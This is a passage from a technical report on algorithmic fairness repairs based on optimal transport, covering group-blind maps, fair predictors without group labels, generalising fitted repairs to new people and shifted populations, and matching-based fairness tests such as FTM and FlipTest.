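Zhou and Mareček choose the plan that minimises

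Σ Cᵢⱼ × γᵢⱼ + ε × Σ γᵢⱼ × (log γᵢⱼ − 1),

where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between values i and j. The second sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, a measure of how widely the plan spreads its mass. Including it with a small weight ε makes the solution unique and lets a computer find it by repeated rescaling:

1. Set every γᵢⱼ to exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), which favours short moves.
2. Rescale the rows so that they add up to the current distribution pᵢ.
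3. Rescale the columns so that they add up to the chosen target distribution.
4. Wherever the groups' shares at a new value j still differ by more than a tolerance Θⱼ, multiply each γᵢⱼ by exp(−νⱼVᵢ). Choose νⱼ so that the difference falls to the tolerance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with a correction for earlier rescalings, until the plan stops changing.

Step 4 makes the repair fair. If group A is over-represented at a new value, this step reduces the mass arriving there from scores typical of A and increases the mass from scores typical of B.

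For any target distribution, at least one plan meets the conditions, and the procedure converges to the best one. But the plan used to prove that one exists gives everyone a random draw from the target, so a fair plan isn't necessarily useful.

Total repair sets every tolerance to 0. With partial repair, the total variation distance between the groups is at most half the sum of the tolerances. For a score with 41 possible values, a tolerance of 0.01 at each value limits the distance to 0.205, and a tolerance of 0.001 limits it to about 0.02. The geometric repair that del Barrio and colleagues criticised has no such limit. Very small tolerances can produce numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent, so Zhou and Mareček recommend values such as 0.01 or 0.001.

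The developer can choose the target distribution. The barycenter would keep changes small, but computing it requires both groups' distributions, whereas the map requires only V. A statistics office could therefore publish V alone. Another option is the distribution an existing model was trained on. Zhou and Mareček describe a school whose new exam format lowers scores, particularly among applicants with fewer resources to adapt. Moving the new scores onto the old distribution lets the school keep its old cut-off.

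### Results on synthetic and real data

Zhou and Mareček tested the map on simulated scores for 10,000 people, 70 percent of them from a group with mean −10 and standard deviation 6 and the rest from a group with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The total variation distance between these groups is about 0.8. Ordinary optimal transport moved the scores as a whole onto the target distribution, but the two groups' scores remained clearly separated. With the fairness condition added, the gap between the groups shrank as the tolerance fell from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.

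They then repaired the Adult income data for sex and for race, and 6,172 records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The number of possible records grows quickly with each extra column, so they reduced most numerical columns of the Adult data to five levels. They repaired only columns where the total variation distance between the groups was above 0.1. For race in the Adult data, these were education and working hours.

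A random forest made predictions for every piece of a split record. The final prediction was positive if the pieces with a positive prediction had at least 5 percent of the person's weight. Zhou and Mareček compared their map, with a tolerance of 0.001, with several other methods:

| Method | When it needs the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Mareček's map | Not for individuals | Ratio closer to 1, fairly small loss of accuracy |
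| Ordinary transport | Never | Same as no repair |
| Barycenter repair | When applied | Groups' features almost equal, larger loss of accuracy on Adult |
| Changing uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group | When applied | Unstable, large loss of accuracy on COMPAS |
| Learned fair representation | In training | Similar to the group-blind map, but more variable |
| Reweighting the training data | In training | Little change in predictions |

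Because the target of ordinary transport was the original distribution, the optimal plan left every record unchanged. The column-wise repair of Feldman and colleagues, which Zhou and Mareček also tested, did not change any values in the Adult data.

The group-blind map worked less well for sex than for race. Zhou and Mareček suspected this was because of education, which strongly affected the forest's predictions but which they had not repaired for sex because its distance was only 0.07. When they repaired age and education and left out working hours, the average disparate impact ratio improved but accuracy fell.

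The 5 percent threshold makes these results harder to interpret. The map equalises the distribution of the pieces, but this does not ensure that equal shares of each group pass the threshold. The low threshold also makes positive predictions more common among people whose records the map splits. A more generous rule often has a ratio closer to 1 even without repair, as with the test scores when the pass mark was 45, so the threshold may account for part of the improvement.

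### When the records do not represent the population

The map relies on the records being an unbiased sample of the population that the statistics describe. If they are not, aᵢ and bᵢ do not match the people in the records. Zhou and Mareček calculated both from the labelled datasets they were repairing, so their experiments do not test this assumption.

Suppose a lender uses the three-score map with the coin toss. Its applicants from group A resemble the population, but those from group B have shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 at the three scores instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a pass mark of 60, 20 percent of A and 40 percent of B would pass without the repair. With the repair, 35 percent of A and 25 percent of B pass, so it reverses the gap instead of closing it.

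The damage is limited because applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. After a total repair, the distance between the groups is therefore at most the distance between group A's applicants and group A's population, plus the corresponding distance for group B. In the example, this bound is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance that remains.

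The lender can detect some violations without knowing anyone's group. If the groups are equally large, 40 percent of its applicants have a score of 50. In the population the share is 30 percent in both groups, so no mixture of the two could produce 40 percent. But a sample can be biased even if its overall distribution matches the population's. This would happen if A's applicants had shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and B's had 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. After the repair, 40 percent of A and 30 percent of B would still pass.

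Loan applicants are rarely a random sample of the population, and a census doesn't contain a bank's internal scores. In countries such as France, where even the census doesn't record race, the necessary statistics may not exist.

### The best predictor that cannot see the group

Zhou and Mareček repair a few columns and leave the model unchanged. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) instead ask which predictor has the lowest squared error among those that satisfy parity and don't use the group as an input.

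They show that the best prediction for a person with features x depends on only two numbers. One is η(x), the average outcome among people with those features. The other measures how strongly the features point to one group:

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B).

This is the same quantity as Vᵢ in Zhou and Mareček's condition. FAUST, the method of Generali Lince and colleagues, also uses such a pair of numbers.

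Parity depends only on where the groups differ. Group A has an excess over group B where Δ is positive, and B has an excess over A where Δ is negative. A predictor satisfies parity exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in both excesses. In the three-score example, A's excess is entirely at 40 and B's is entirely at 60, so those two scores had to have the same outputs.

The best predictor is therefore the solution to a barycenter problem. It moves the two excesses to a common distribution, and changing a prediction from η to y costs (η − y)²/|Δ|. The division by |Δ| accounts for the number of people involved, because a weak signal means that it takes more people to make up the same amount of excess. When the solution matches people with features x₁ and x₂, both receive the prediction

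(η₁/|Δ₁| + η₂/|Δ₂|) / (1/|Δ₁| + 1/|Δ₂|).

People for whom Δ is 0 keep their original prediction. If the features fully reveal everyone's group, the weights become the groups' population shares, and the result is the group-aware barycenter repair. Otherwise, the repair generally has no explicit formula. The theory covers two groups and, under mild conditions, guarantees a unique best predictor.

Suppose two groups of equal size contain three types of applicant:

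| Type | Share of all applicants | Chance of belonging to A | Original prediction | Best fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 60 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 55 | 55 |

Δ is 1.2 for type 1 and −0.4 for type 2, so the repair moves type 1 predictions three times as far. It changes the average prediction from 54.2 in group A and 51.8 in group B to 53 in both. But it also lowers the predictions of type 1 applicants in B, the disadvantaged group, by 7.5 points, because their features resemble those of group A.

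The repair also changes the order within each group. For example, a type 1 applicant who used to rank above a type 3 applicant from the same group now ranks lower. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original predictor is unfair and the features never determine anyone's group with certainty, every group-blind predictor that satisfies parity must reverse or tie some pairs within a group that the original ranked differently. A repair that uses each person's group can preserve the order within groups.

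A feature can affect predictions even if it is unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a hobby is more common in one group, it changes Δ, and two equally qualified applicants can receive different predictions because of it. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment, since the predictor effectively relies on an estimate of the attribute it is not allowed to use.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions, where the best group-blind rule accepts a person if η(x) ≥ y + κ × Δ(x). Here y is the ordinary threshold, and κ is chosen to equalise the acceptance rates. If κ is positive, people whose features resemble those of group A face a higher threshold. Because κ changes with y, an employer that becomes more selective may accept someone it would previously have rejected. When this happens, applying a threshold to the best fair numerical prediction does not give the best fair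 decision at every threshold, although it does when the group is known.

US rules also require lenders to tell rejected applicants which factors led to the decision. In *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), of Discover Financial Services, point out that transport makes a model's output harder to explain. They instead subtract a weighted sum of simple functions of the features from a trained model's output. They choose the weights by penalising both prediction error and the gap between the groups. The corrected model does not use the protected attribute as an input, and the lender can still calculate how much each feature contributed. But measuring the gap while choosing the weights requires group labels or estimates of them, and a penalty does not guarantee parity.

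## Applying a fitted repair to new people and changed populations

A transport plan covers only the people in the sample used to fit it, so the exact parity that del Barrio and colleagues achieved on the Adult data applies only to the 2,500 people in their sample. An employer or lender needs a repair that also works for new applicants, who may differ from earlier ones.

### Why a plan does not cover new records

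In the small example from the start of the report, one group has scores of 40 and 60, and the plan moves them to 30, 50 and 70. The plan has no row for a new member of the group who scores 47. Infinitely many functions match the plan at 40 and 60 but differ at 47. To choose one, the developer has to assume something about scores between the fitted ones, for example that similar scores should move by similar amounts.

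For a single number, ranks provide this assumption. A score of 47 has a rank among the fitted scores, and the rank formula turns it into a repaired score. Chzhen and colleagues used this to guarantee an expected KS gap of at most 6/√(N + 1) for new people. Records with several columns can't be ranked this way.

A developer could also add the new records to the old ones and recompute the plan. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021) note in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* that computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so the computation takes about eight times as long when the data doubles. The new plan may also change the repaired values of people the organisation has already made decisions about.

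### Fitting on a small labelled sample

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, fit the repair on a small sample with known protected attributes and then apply it to a much larger archive. Their example is an employer who knows every applicant's education and career history, but knows the religion and gender of only the few who filled in a survey.

Unlike demographic parity, their fairness criterion requires the features to have the same distribution in both protected groups only among people with the same value of an unprotected attribute U, such as whether they have a college education. They regard unequal access to college as a social problem that data repair should not try to correct.

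This criterion can leave a large gap in overall selection rates. If 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have degrees, and an employer selects 50 percent of graduates and 10 percent of non-graduates from each group, it selects 26 percent of A and 18 percent of B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.69, even though people with the same degree status have the same chance in both groups.

The fitting procedure has three steps, which Langbridge and colleagues carry out separately for each feature and each level of U:

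1. Lay out a grid of evenly spaced values from the lowest to the highest value in the labelled sample.
2. Estimate each group's distribution on the grid by placing a small bell curve on every record and adding the curves up.
3. Compute the equally weighted barycenter on the same grid, and a transport plan from each group to the barycenter.

Smoothing assigns a share of the group even to grid values that no fitted record has, so the plan has a row for every grid value. The grid also limits the size of the problem, since with 50 grid values each plan has 2,500 entries, however many records the archive contains.

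A new record usually falls between two grid values, and two random draws determine its repaired value. Suppose the grid for weekly working hours includes 40 and 42, and a woman in the archive works 41.5 hours. This is three quarters of the way from 40 to 42, so the first draw selects 42 with 75 percent probability and 40 otherwise. If it selects 42, the second draw uses the plan's row for 42. If that row sends 60 percent of its mass to 44 and 40 percent to 46, her repaired value is 44 or 46 with those probabilities.

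The second draw replaces the record splitting that del Barrio and colleagues use. It keeps one record per person, but two people with identical records can receive different values. As the grid becomes finer, the plan approaches a map, which gives identical records the same value.

### How much of the gap remained in the archive

Langbridge and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For groups with densities f and g, this is the average of log(f/g) over people in the group with density f. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Because it changes when the groups swap roles, they average the two directions, then average over the levels of U.

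They first simulated 5,500 records with two features, fitted the repair on 500 and applied it to the other 5,000. They repeated this 200 times. For the Adult data, they fitted it on 10,000 records and applied it to 35,222, with sex as the protected attribute and college education as U. The last column gives the result of the point-wise repair by del Barrio and colleagues, in the version that averages each person's meeting points:

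| Feature | Fitted, before | Fitted, after | New, before | New, after | Fitted, point-wise repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first | 7.49 | 0.09 | 6.28 | 0.39 | 0.007 |
| Simulation, second | 7.27 | 0.09 | 6.38 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| Adult, age | 1.108 | 0.339 | 0.546 | 0.310 | 0.195 |
| Adult, weekly hours | 2.700 | 0.532 | 1.311 | 0.367 | 2.126 |

In the simulation, the repair removed about 99 percent of the gap from the records it was fitted on and 93 to 94 percent from new ones. On the Adult archive, it removed 72 percent of the gap in hours but only 43 percent of the gap in age.

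The point-wise repair was better on three of the four features, but it provides no repaired values for the archive. It removed little of the gap in working hours, possibly because many people report the same round number of hours, and averaging their meeting points can create values that occur in only one group.

The simulated groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, so the true divergence is 0.5 per feature. The reported estimates of 6 to 7.5 must therefore be much too high, and comparisons between them are more reliable than the values themselves.

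On the Adult data, the gap before repair was about half as large in the archive as in the fitted sample. Langbridge and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are not stationary, so the distribution differs between the two sets. But in the simulation, the gap before repair was also smaller in the archive, even though both sets were drawn from the same distribution. Some of the difference in the Adult data may therefore come from how they estimate the divergence.

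The remaining gap is not negligible, even at face value. A divergence of 0.367 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.43, by Pinsker's inequality. Langbridge and colleagues did not train a classifier on the repaired data, so the experiment does not measure the disparate impact ratio or the loss of accuracy. They also repair each feature separately, so combinations of features can still differ between groups, as they can after the column-wise repair of 2014.

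They found that a labelled sample of about 500 was enough for 5,000 simulated records, and that using more than about 30 grid values brought no further improvement. Both figures come from smooth, bell-shaped distributions. For the Adult data they used 250 grid values.

The method is also group-aware, so to apply the repair, the developer must know or accurately estimate the protected attribute of everyone in the archive, not just of the people in the small labelled sample used to fit it.

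Wrong group labels can undo much of the benefit of a repair. Suppose a developer knows the exact maps for the test-score example at the start of the report, but 10 percent of the labels in each group are wrong. B's map is then applied to the scores of mislabeled members of A, which gives them a mean of 70 instead of 55. Mislabeled members of B get a mean of 47.5. With a pass mark of 60, 30 percent of A and 23 percent of B pass, a ratio of 0.75. Real errors may do more or less damage, because a model that estimates people's groups makes more mistakes about some people than others.

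### Turning a plan into a map

De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes extend a fitted matching to a continuous map, which avoids the grid and the random draws. Their method works on whole records. It starts with two samples of equal size, so the optimal plan matches each record with exactly one record in the other group.

The first step divides the space of possible records into regions, one around each fitted record, and sends everyone in a region to the same place. If fitted scores of 40 and 60 move to 46 and 58, the boundary is at 50, so a person who scores 49.9 receives 46 and one who scores 50.1 receives 58.

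The second step smooths these jumps so that the repaired value rises continuously between the two fitted points. The published formula is guaranteed to reproduce the fitted pairs only if the target values are within 1 of zero, so a developer would have to rescale scores like these first.

The regions and the smoothing preserve cyclical monotonicity, a property that the true optimal map also has. It generalises the idea of keeping people in order. If a set of matches has this property, no exchange of partners among the matched records can reduce the total squared distance.

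De Lara and colleagues prove that the extended map converges to the true optimal map for almost every record as the sample grows. The main condition is that the first group's records fill a convex region with no empty gaps. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a developer cannot use it to work out how close the extended map is to the true one after 1,000 or 10,000 records.

De-Diego and colleagues use this construction to build a repair that moves both groups to their barycenter, and they give a faster algorithm for finding the smoothest possible map. They also offer a version that skips the smoothing where the fitted records are dense, because the jumps between neighbouring regions are small there.

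De-Diego and colleagues tested the repair by cross-validation, fitting it on the training part of each split and applying the extended map to the rest. On the 1,000 German credit records, with groups split at age 25, the disparate impact ratio improved for at least one of three classifiers, and accuracy barely changed. When Feldman and colleagues fully repaired the same dataset, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The two results are compatible because De-Diego and colleagues repaired only the credit amount. The classifiers could therefore still use age-related information in the other columns.

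Only 19 percent of the people in the data are 25 or younger. In a test set of 100 people, a ratio would depend on about 19 people in that age group, so it could vary widely from split to split.

A neural network can also serve as the map, since it produces an output for any input. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), a logistic regression trained on unrepaired Adult data had a ratio of 0.509, compared with 1.013 for one trained on data repaired by a neural method. The neural methods in the comparison tended to preserve accuracy but leave some of the gap, while methods that work directly on the sample points closed more of it and lost more accuracy.

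### More columns and smaller groups need more data

All these extensions estimate the movement of a new record from fitted records near it, but as columns are added, there are soon no near records. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains one record on average has sides of 0.0001 with one column, 0.01 with two, 0.16 with five and 0.40 with ten. With ten columns, the fitted record nearest to a new person's record can therefore differ from it by a large part of the range in several columns at once.

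With n samples in k dimensions, the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/k), which is slow when k is large. This also limits the repair of neural representations. A joint grid becomes impractical in even fewer dimensions. With fifty values per feature, it has 2,500 combinations for two features and almost 10^17 for ten. Langbridge and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate plan for each feature.

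Small groups make the shortage worse. In the simulation, the smallest combination of protected group and level of U made up 5 percent of the population, or about 25 of the 500 fitted records. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, so a sample of 10,000 people contains fewer than ten per subgroup on average.

*Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) proposes a rule for deciding when a subgroup has enough records. The developer updates the estimate of the subgroup's distribution after each new record, and stops collecting once another record changes the estimate by less than a chosen amount, measured by KL divergence. The number of records then depends on how complicated the subgroup's distribution is, not on how common the subgroup is.

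In simulations, the quality of the repair stayed about the same even when one level of U made up only 2.5 percent of the population. The repair was worse when a sample of the same total size contained the subgroups in their natural proportions.

Langbridge and colleagues also compared the stopping rule with their earlier grid method on data where each subgroup was a mixture of two clusters. They report the logarithm of the share of the gap that remained. If these are natural logarithms, about 0.5 percent of the gap remained in new records with the stopping rule and 1.5 percent with the grid method. On the fitted records, about a millionth remained, thousands of times less than in new records. The stopping rule changed the distributions more than the grid method did, with a "damage" score of 0.43 compared with 0.33.

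The Adult data show a similar difference for age, with 0.4 percent of the gap remaining in the fitted records and 14 percent in new ones. For capital gains, the figures were 14 and 21 percent. For capital losses, 56 percent remained in the fitted records and 30 percent in new ones, while the point-wise repair tripled the gap. Their first paper left out both capital columns because men and women had nearly the same distributions before any repair. Dividing by such a small initial gap makes the percentages for these columns unstable.

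A developer can use the rule to decide when to stop sampling, but may still need a large sample to find enough members of a rare subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 2.5 percent of the population and the rule requires 200 of its members, random sampling would take about 8,000 people. Recruiting directly from the subgroup would work with fewer people, as long as the recruits are typical of it.

### When a group changes after the fit

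Even a perfectly estimated map can fail if the population changes. Suppose group B's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the repair moves them to a common distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The map is

T(x) = m + (s/σ) × (x − μ).

If B's mean later rises by δ and its spread stays the same, the repaired scores have mean

m + (s/σ) × δ.

Group A's repaired scores still have mean m, so the two groups' means now differ by (s/σ) × δ. Because the two repaired distributions have the same shape, the size of this difference is also the W2 distance between them. The KS gap is 2Φ(|δ|/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The KS gap therefore depends only on the size of the change relative to B's own spread.

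For the test scores, σ is 5 and s is 7.5, so the repair multiplies any change in B's mean by 1.5. With a pass mark of 60, the results are:

| Change in B's mean | B's mean after repair | KS gap | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 49 | 0.31 | 25% | 7% |
| −1 | 53.5 | 0.08 | 25% | 19% |
| 0 | 55 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| +1 | 56.5 | 0.08 | 25% | 32% |
| +4 | 61 | 0.31 | 25% | 55% |

A one-point change in either direction pushes the ratio of the lower to the higher pass rate below 0.8. If B improves by four points, the old repair gives B more than twice the other group's pass rate, even though B's unrepaired scores are still six points lower on average.

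A change that affects both groups equally can also create a gap between their repaired scores. If an easier exam raises everyone's score by four points, A's repaired mean rises by three points and B's by six, because the two maps scale the scores by different amounts. At the pass mark of 60, 39 percent of A and 55 percent of B would then pass.

Sampling error has the same effect as a real change. A group mean estimated from n records is typically off by about σ/√n. With 25 records from group B, that is one point, as in the −1 and +1 rows of the table. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of a point takes 2,500 records.

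If the population changes after the repair is fitted, the total variation distance between the repaired groups can grow by at most the sum of the distances that the two groups' own distributions have moved, as with the group-blind map. Changes that are small in total variation therefore cause small violations of parity.

A change in the groups' relative sizes alone does not affect parity, because each group's repaired scores keep the same distribution. However, the old maps then change scores more than necessary. If group A grows from half of the population to 90 percent, the mean squared change in scores remains 31.25 with the old maps, but would be only 11.25 with newly fitted ones.

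An organisation can check for changes by comparing the groups' repaired scores, which requires recent records with group labels. It does not have to wait to see who repays a loan or does well in a job.

### Tests across states and years

The published tests described here cover real changes in place and time, but they use fairness methods other than the transport repairs in the calculations above. The most relevant is *Retiring Adult*, which uses US census survey data from all fifty states for 2014 to 2018. Its task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it measures parity between racial groups.

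One of its methods trains an ordinary model and then sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of each is accepted. This is close to what a transport repair does at a single pass mark. For the test scores, thresholds of 66.7 for A and 53.3 for B accept exactly the same people as the barycenter repair with a pass mark of 60. The test is therefore also evidence about transport, but only for one pass mark and for repairing outputs rather than inputs.

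When the model and its thresholds came from one state and the test data from another, accuracy and the parity gap varied substantially and unpredictably. A model that satisfied parity in its original state often did not in others. Results were much more stable over time. Models that satisfied parity on national data from 2014 still did so in 2018, although their accuracy fell slightly. The same was true of a method that changes the input data and one that constrains training.

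*Retiring Adult* does not explain why time mattered less than place. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) offers a possible explanation, based on 1.6 million records from the same survey. The features were far more likely than the outcome to change between states, while the outcome was more likely than any of the features to change between years. Parity depends on the features and the groups but not on the outcome, so a change in how features relate to income can make a model less accurate without making its selection rates less equal. But four years is a short period, and a recession or a new admissions test could change the features quickly.

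Fitting separately in each state did not reduce accuracy. With the group-specific thresholds, one national model was 79.2 percent accurate and had a parity gap of 0.3 points. Models and thresholds fitted state by state were 80.2 percent accurate overall, with a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction. Without any fairness method, the national gap was 17.7 points. A small state might not have enough records for a separate transport repair, particularly if the repair covers many columns.

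*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) studies changes in the groups' relative sizes. If a model approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, its overall approval rate is 76 percent when the second group makes up a tenth of the population and 60 percent when it makes up half. Under exact parity, the overall rate would not change with the groups' relative sizes.

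They therefore train a mixture of models to keep the overall approval rate close to a fixed target across a range of possible group sizes. In a test that applied models trained on California to 11 other states, this method stayed closest to the target in every state. The guarantee assumes that people within each group remain the same, so it does not cover the kind of change in the table of test scores. On the Adult data, the method also lost more accuracy than its rivals when the goal was low unfairness under parity.

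### One repair for every task

Repairing the input data is attractive because anyone can then use the data for any purpose. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves strict limits on this benefit, and they apply to every fixed way of representing people, including transport repairs.

The first result is that no representation can guarantee demographic parity in every possible population, unless it only allows rules that treat everyone alike. If a decision rule accepts some people and rejects others, there must be a type of person in one group whom it accepts and a type in the other group whom it rejects. In a population made up only of these two types, the rule accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

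This is a worst case, and such extreme populations are rare. It is consistent with the limit calculated earlier, which allows only small violations after small changes. But it means no one can certify a dataset as fair for all future uses without knowing who the future applicants will be. Lechner and colleagues give the example of university programmes, whose applicants differ between subjects and from year to year.

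They also describe a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from another, although the data used to learn the representation had twice as many people from the second group as from the first. Parity would break only if the people within each group differed from those in the original data, because a change in group proportions alone does not affect it.

If the population stays the same, a complete repair of the records guarantees parity for every new task, because parity does not depend on the outcome.

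Equalised odds depends on the outcome, and the second result applies to it even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and graduation, and that every rule based on it satisfies equalised odds for both tasks. The perfect predictor of graduation is one of these rules, so the share of people who graduate must be the same in both groups, both among those who repay and among those who do not. Similarly, the perfect predictor of repayment requires the share who repay to be the same in both groups, both among those who graduate and among those who do not.

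Together, these conditions fix the proportions of all four combinations of repaying and graduating, so no representation can meet all the requirements unless both groups have the same repayment rate and the same graduation rate. Tasks with exactly opposite outcomes, such as repaying and defaulting, are a trivial exception missing from the printed theorem.

The theorem does not rule out representations that allow good but imperfect predictions, or that satisfy equalised odds for only one task. A developer who wants equalised odds for a new task therefore needs outcome data for that task, as in the training penalty of Buyl and De Bie.

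### Unequal subgroups inside equal groups

A repair can also work on new people from an unchanged population and still leave subgroups far apart. Suppose a developer repairs test scores to reduce sex bias, after which a quarter of men and a quarter of women pass. Every woman in a subgroup making up as much as three quarters of all women could still fail, because equal pass rates for men and women don't limit the differences among women.

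Rank-preserving repairs tend to keep such differences. In one simulated group from the study of the stopping rule, 80 percent of people have values around −1 and 20 percent have values around −5. The optimal map for a single feature keeps people in the same order, so nearly everyone in the second cluster still has the lowest values after the repair. A decision rule that accepts only the top quarter would accept almost none of them.

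Langbridge and colleagues included these clusters to imitate the effect of overlapping attributes such as sex and race. Their measure compares the two protected groups as wholes, so a score of zero would not mean that the clusters were equal. The experiment shows that the method can fit groups with several clusters, but not that it makes the clusters equal.

One remedy is to repair for combinations of the attributes that define the subgroups, as Feldman and colleagues did for race and sex, if the developer has recorded those attributes. This requires enough people in each combination. Chzhen and colleagues' guarantee needs 3,600 records per group for an expected KS gap of 0.1. If the smallest combination makes up 2.5 percent of the population, collecting that many records from it takes a random sample of about 144,000 people.

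## Who is matched with whom: what repair does to individuals

A repair that gives two groups the same distribution of scores also pairs their members. A transport map from one group to the other matches each person with a counterpart, while a repair that moves both groups to a common distribution pairs people who end up with the same score. Different pairings can achieve parity, but they help and harm different people.

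Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, A and B. One lending model approves everyone above 50. Another approves the members of A above 50 and the members of B below 50. Both models approve half of each group, so they satisfy parity. But the first pairs people with equal scores, while the second pairs each person with someone 50 points away. A member of B who scores 90 gets a loan from the first model and a rejection from the second. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fairness Through Matching* to argue that developers should choose the pairing deliberately.

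### Choosing the pairs before training

Kim and colleagues prove that every model that satisfies parity implies a transport map between the groups. If the groups are the same size and no two people in a group have the same prediction, we can find this map by sorting each group by prediction and pairing people of equal rank. Under parity, the two people in each pair have the same prediction.

They then turn the idea around. For a model f and any map T from group A to group B, they define matched demographic parity as the average, over the members of A, of

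| f(x, A) − f(T(x), B) |.

This matched gap is never smaller than the W1 distance between the groups' predictions, so a small gap means the two distributions of predictions are close, whichever map the developer chose. A small gap does not guarantee equal decisions at a particular threshold. If every prediction is 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, the matched gap is 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of A and none of B.

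The FTM method minimises the prediction loss plus a multiple of the matched gap. It solves a new transport problem for each small batch of training records. The trained model can score new people without the transport map, but it uses their protected attribute as an input.

Kim and colleagues recommend two maps. One minimises the squared distance between the features of paired people. Similar people are more likely to belong to the same subgroup, such as people over 60, so treating them alike also limits the gap within subgroups. If predictions change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap within a subgroup is at most the sum of three terms:

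- L times the root mean squared distance between partners;
- the total variation distance between the two groups' members within the subgroup;
- the matched gap divided by the subgroup's share of its group (the smaller of the two shares).

The last term makes the bound weak for small subgroups, and no choice of map can reduce the middle one.

The other map penalises pairing people with different outcomes, which brings the model closer to equalised odds. On the Adult data, at the same level of parity, it raised accuracy from 82.6 to 83.0 percent and reduced the average gap in true- and false-positive rates from 2.7 to 2.0 points. However, the people it paired had less similar features.

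On four datasets, FTM's accuracy was competitive with three other training methods, though usually not the best. Its main advantage was within subgroups. The table shows the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions on Dutch census data, where the task is to predict a high-level occupation and all methods had the same overall level of parity:

| Method | Gap among married people | Gap among unmarried people |
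|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | 25.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 37.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Adversarial training | 23.7 points | 9.5 points |
| FTM | 20.4 points | 6.8 points |

FTM left the smallest gap among married people, but that gap was still large, at 20 points. It also had the smallest gaps in two age groups of the German credit data, but with only 200 people in each test set, most of those differences were within the margin of error.

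### Comparing a woman with her male counterpart

A pairing can also be used to test a model that somebody else built. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport to pair each woman with a man and checks whether the model treats the two differently. The women whose decision differs from their counterpart's form the flipset. Some are rejected although their counterpart is hired, and others are hired although their counterpart is rejected. If there are as many women as men and the map is exact, these two sets are the same size if and only if the model satisfies parity. Two large sets of equal size therefore show differences in treatment that a parity check would miss.

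Black and colleagues tried this on a hiring model that another team had designed to equalise hiring rates. The applicants were synthetic and had two features, work experience and hair length. The model hired 27 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Of 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model was using hair length as a stand-in for gender, so it reached similar hiring rates by favouring long-haired applicants.

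The counts are approximate because a neural network estimated the map. With an exact map, the sizes of the two sets would differ by about 300, which is the difference in the number of people hired. They actually differed by 500. When the network mapped a distribution onto itself, where nobody should change, each set still contained about 3 percent of people.

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) develop the theory behind such comparisons in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. Changing only the gender in a man's record can produce an implausible woman, such as one who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. They instead define a counterfactual model as a set of transport plans, one for each pair of groups, so that the counterparts together follow the other group's real distribution. Reversing the plan from one group to another must give the plan for the opposite direction.

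Many plans meet this definition, including one that pairs people at random and so gives no useful information about any individual. De Lara and colleagues favour the optimal plan because it keeps counterparts as similar as possible.

### When a counterpart is a causal counterfactual

Certain conditions must hold for a person's closest match in the other group to represent who that person would have been as a member of that group.

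First, if the members of A had belonged to B, their features would have had to follow B's actual distribution. This fails when something else influences both group membership and the features. Second, the causal pairing must also be the cheapest one. De Lara and colleagues show that this holds for linear additive models, in which group membership shifts the features by a fixed amount. Kim and colleagues prove it for linear models with normally distributed noise, where the groups may differ in their means m and in the overall scale σ of the noise. The counterpart in B of a person with features x in A is then

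m_B + (σ_B/σ_A) × (x − m_A).

For the test scores from the start of the report, this pairs a 70 in group A with a 55 in group B.

Optimal transport and causal counterfactuals can disagree even in a simple linear model. Suppose each person has a mathematics score and a writing score, both measured from the average, and group membership has no effect on mathematics. In group A, the writing score is the mathematics score plus a part independent of it. In group B, the writing score is only the independent part. The mathematics score and the independent part are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A member of A with scores of 1 and 1 has an independent part of 0, so their causal counterfactual in B has scores of 1 and 0. Optimal transport gives 0.89 and 0.45. It changes the mathematics score, even though group membership doesn't affect it, because spreading the change over both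 scores makes the total squared distance smaller.

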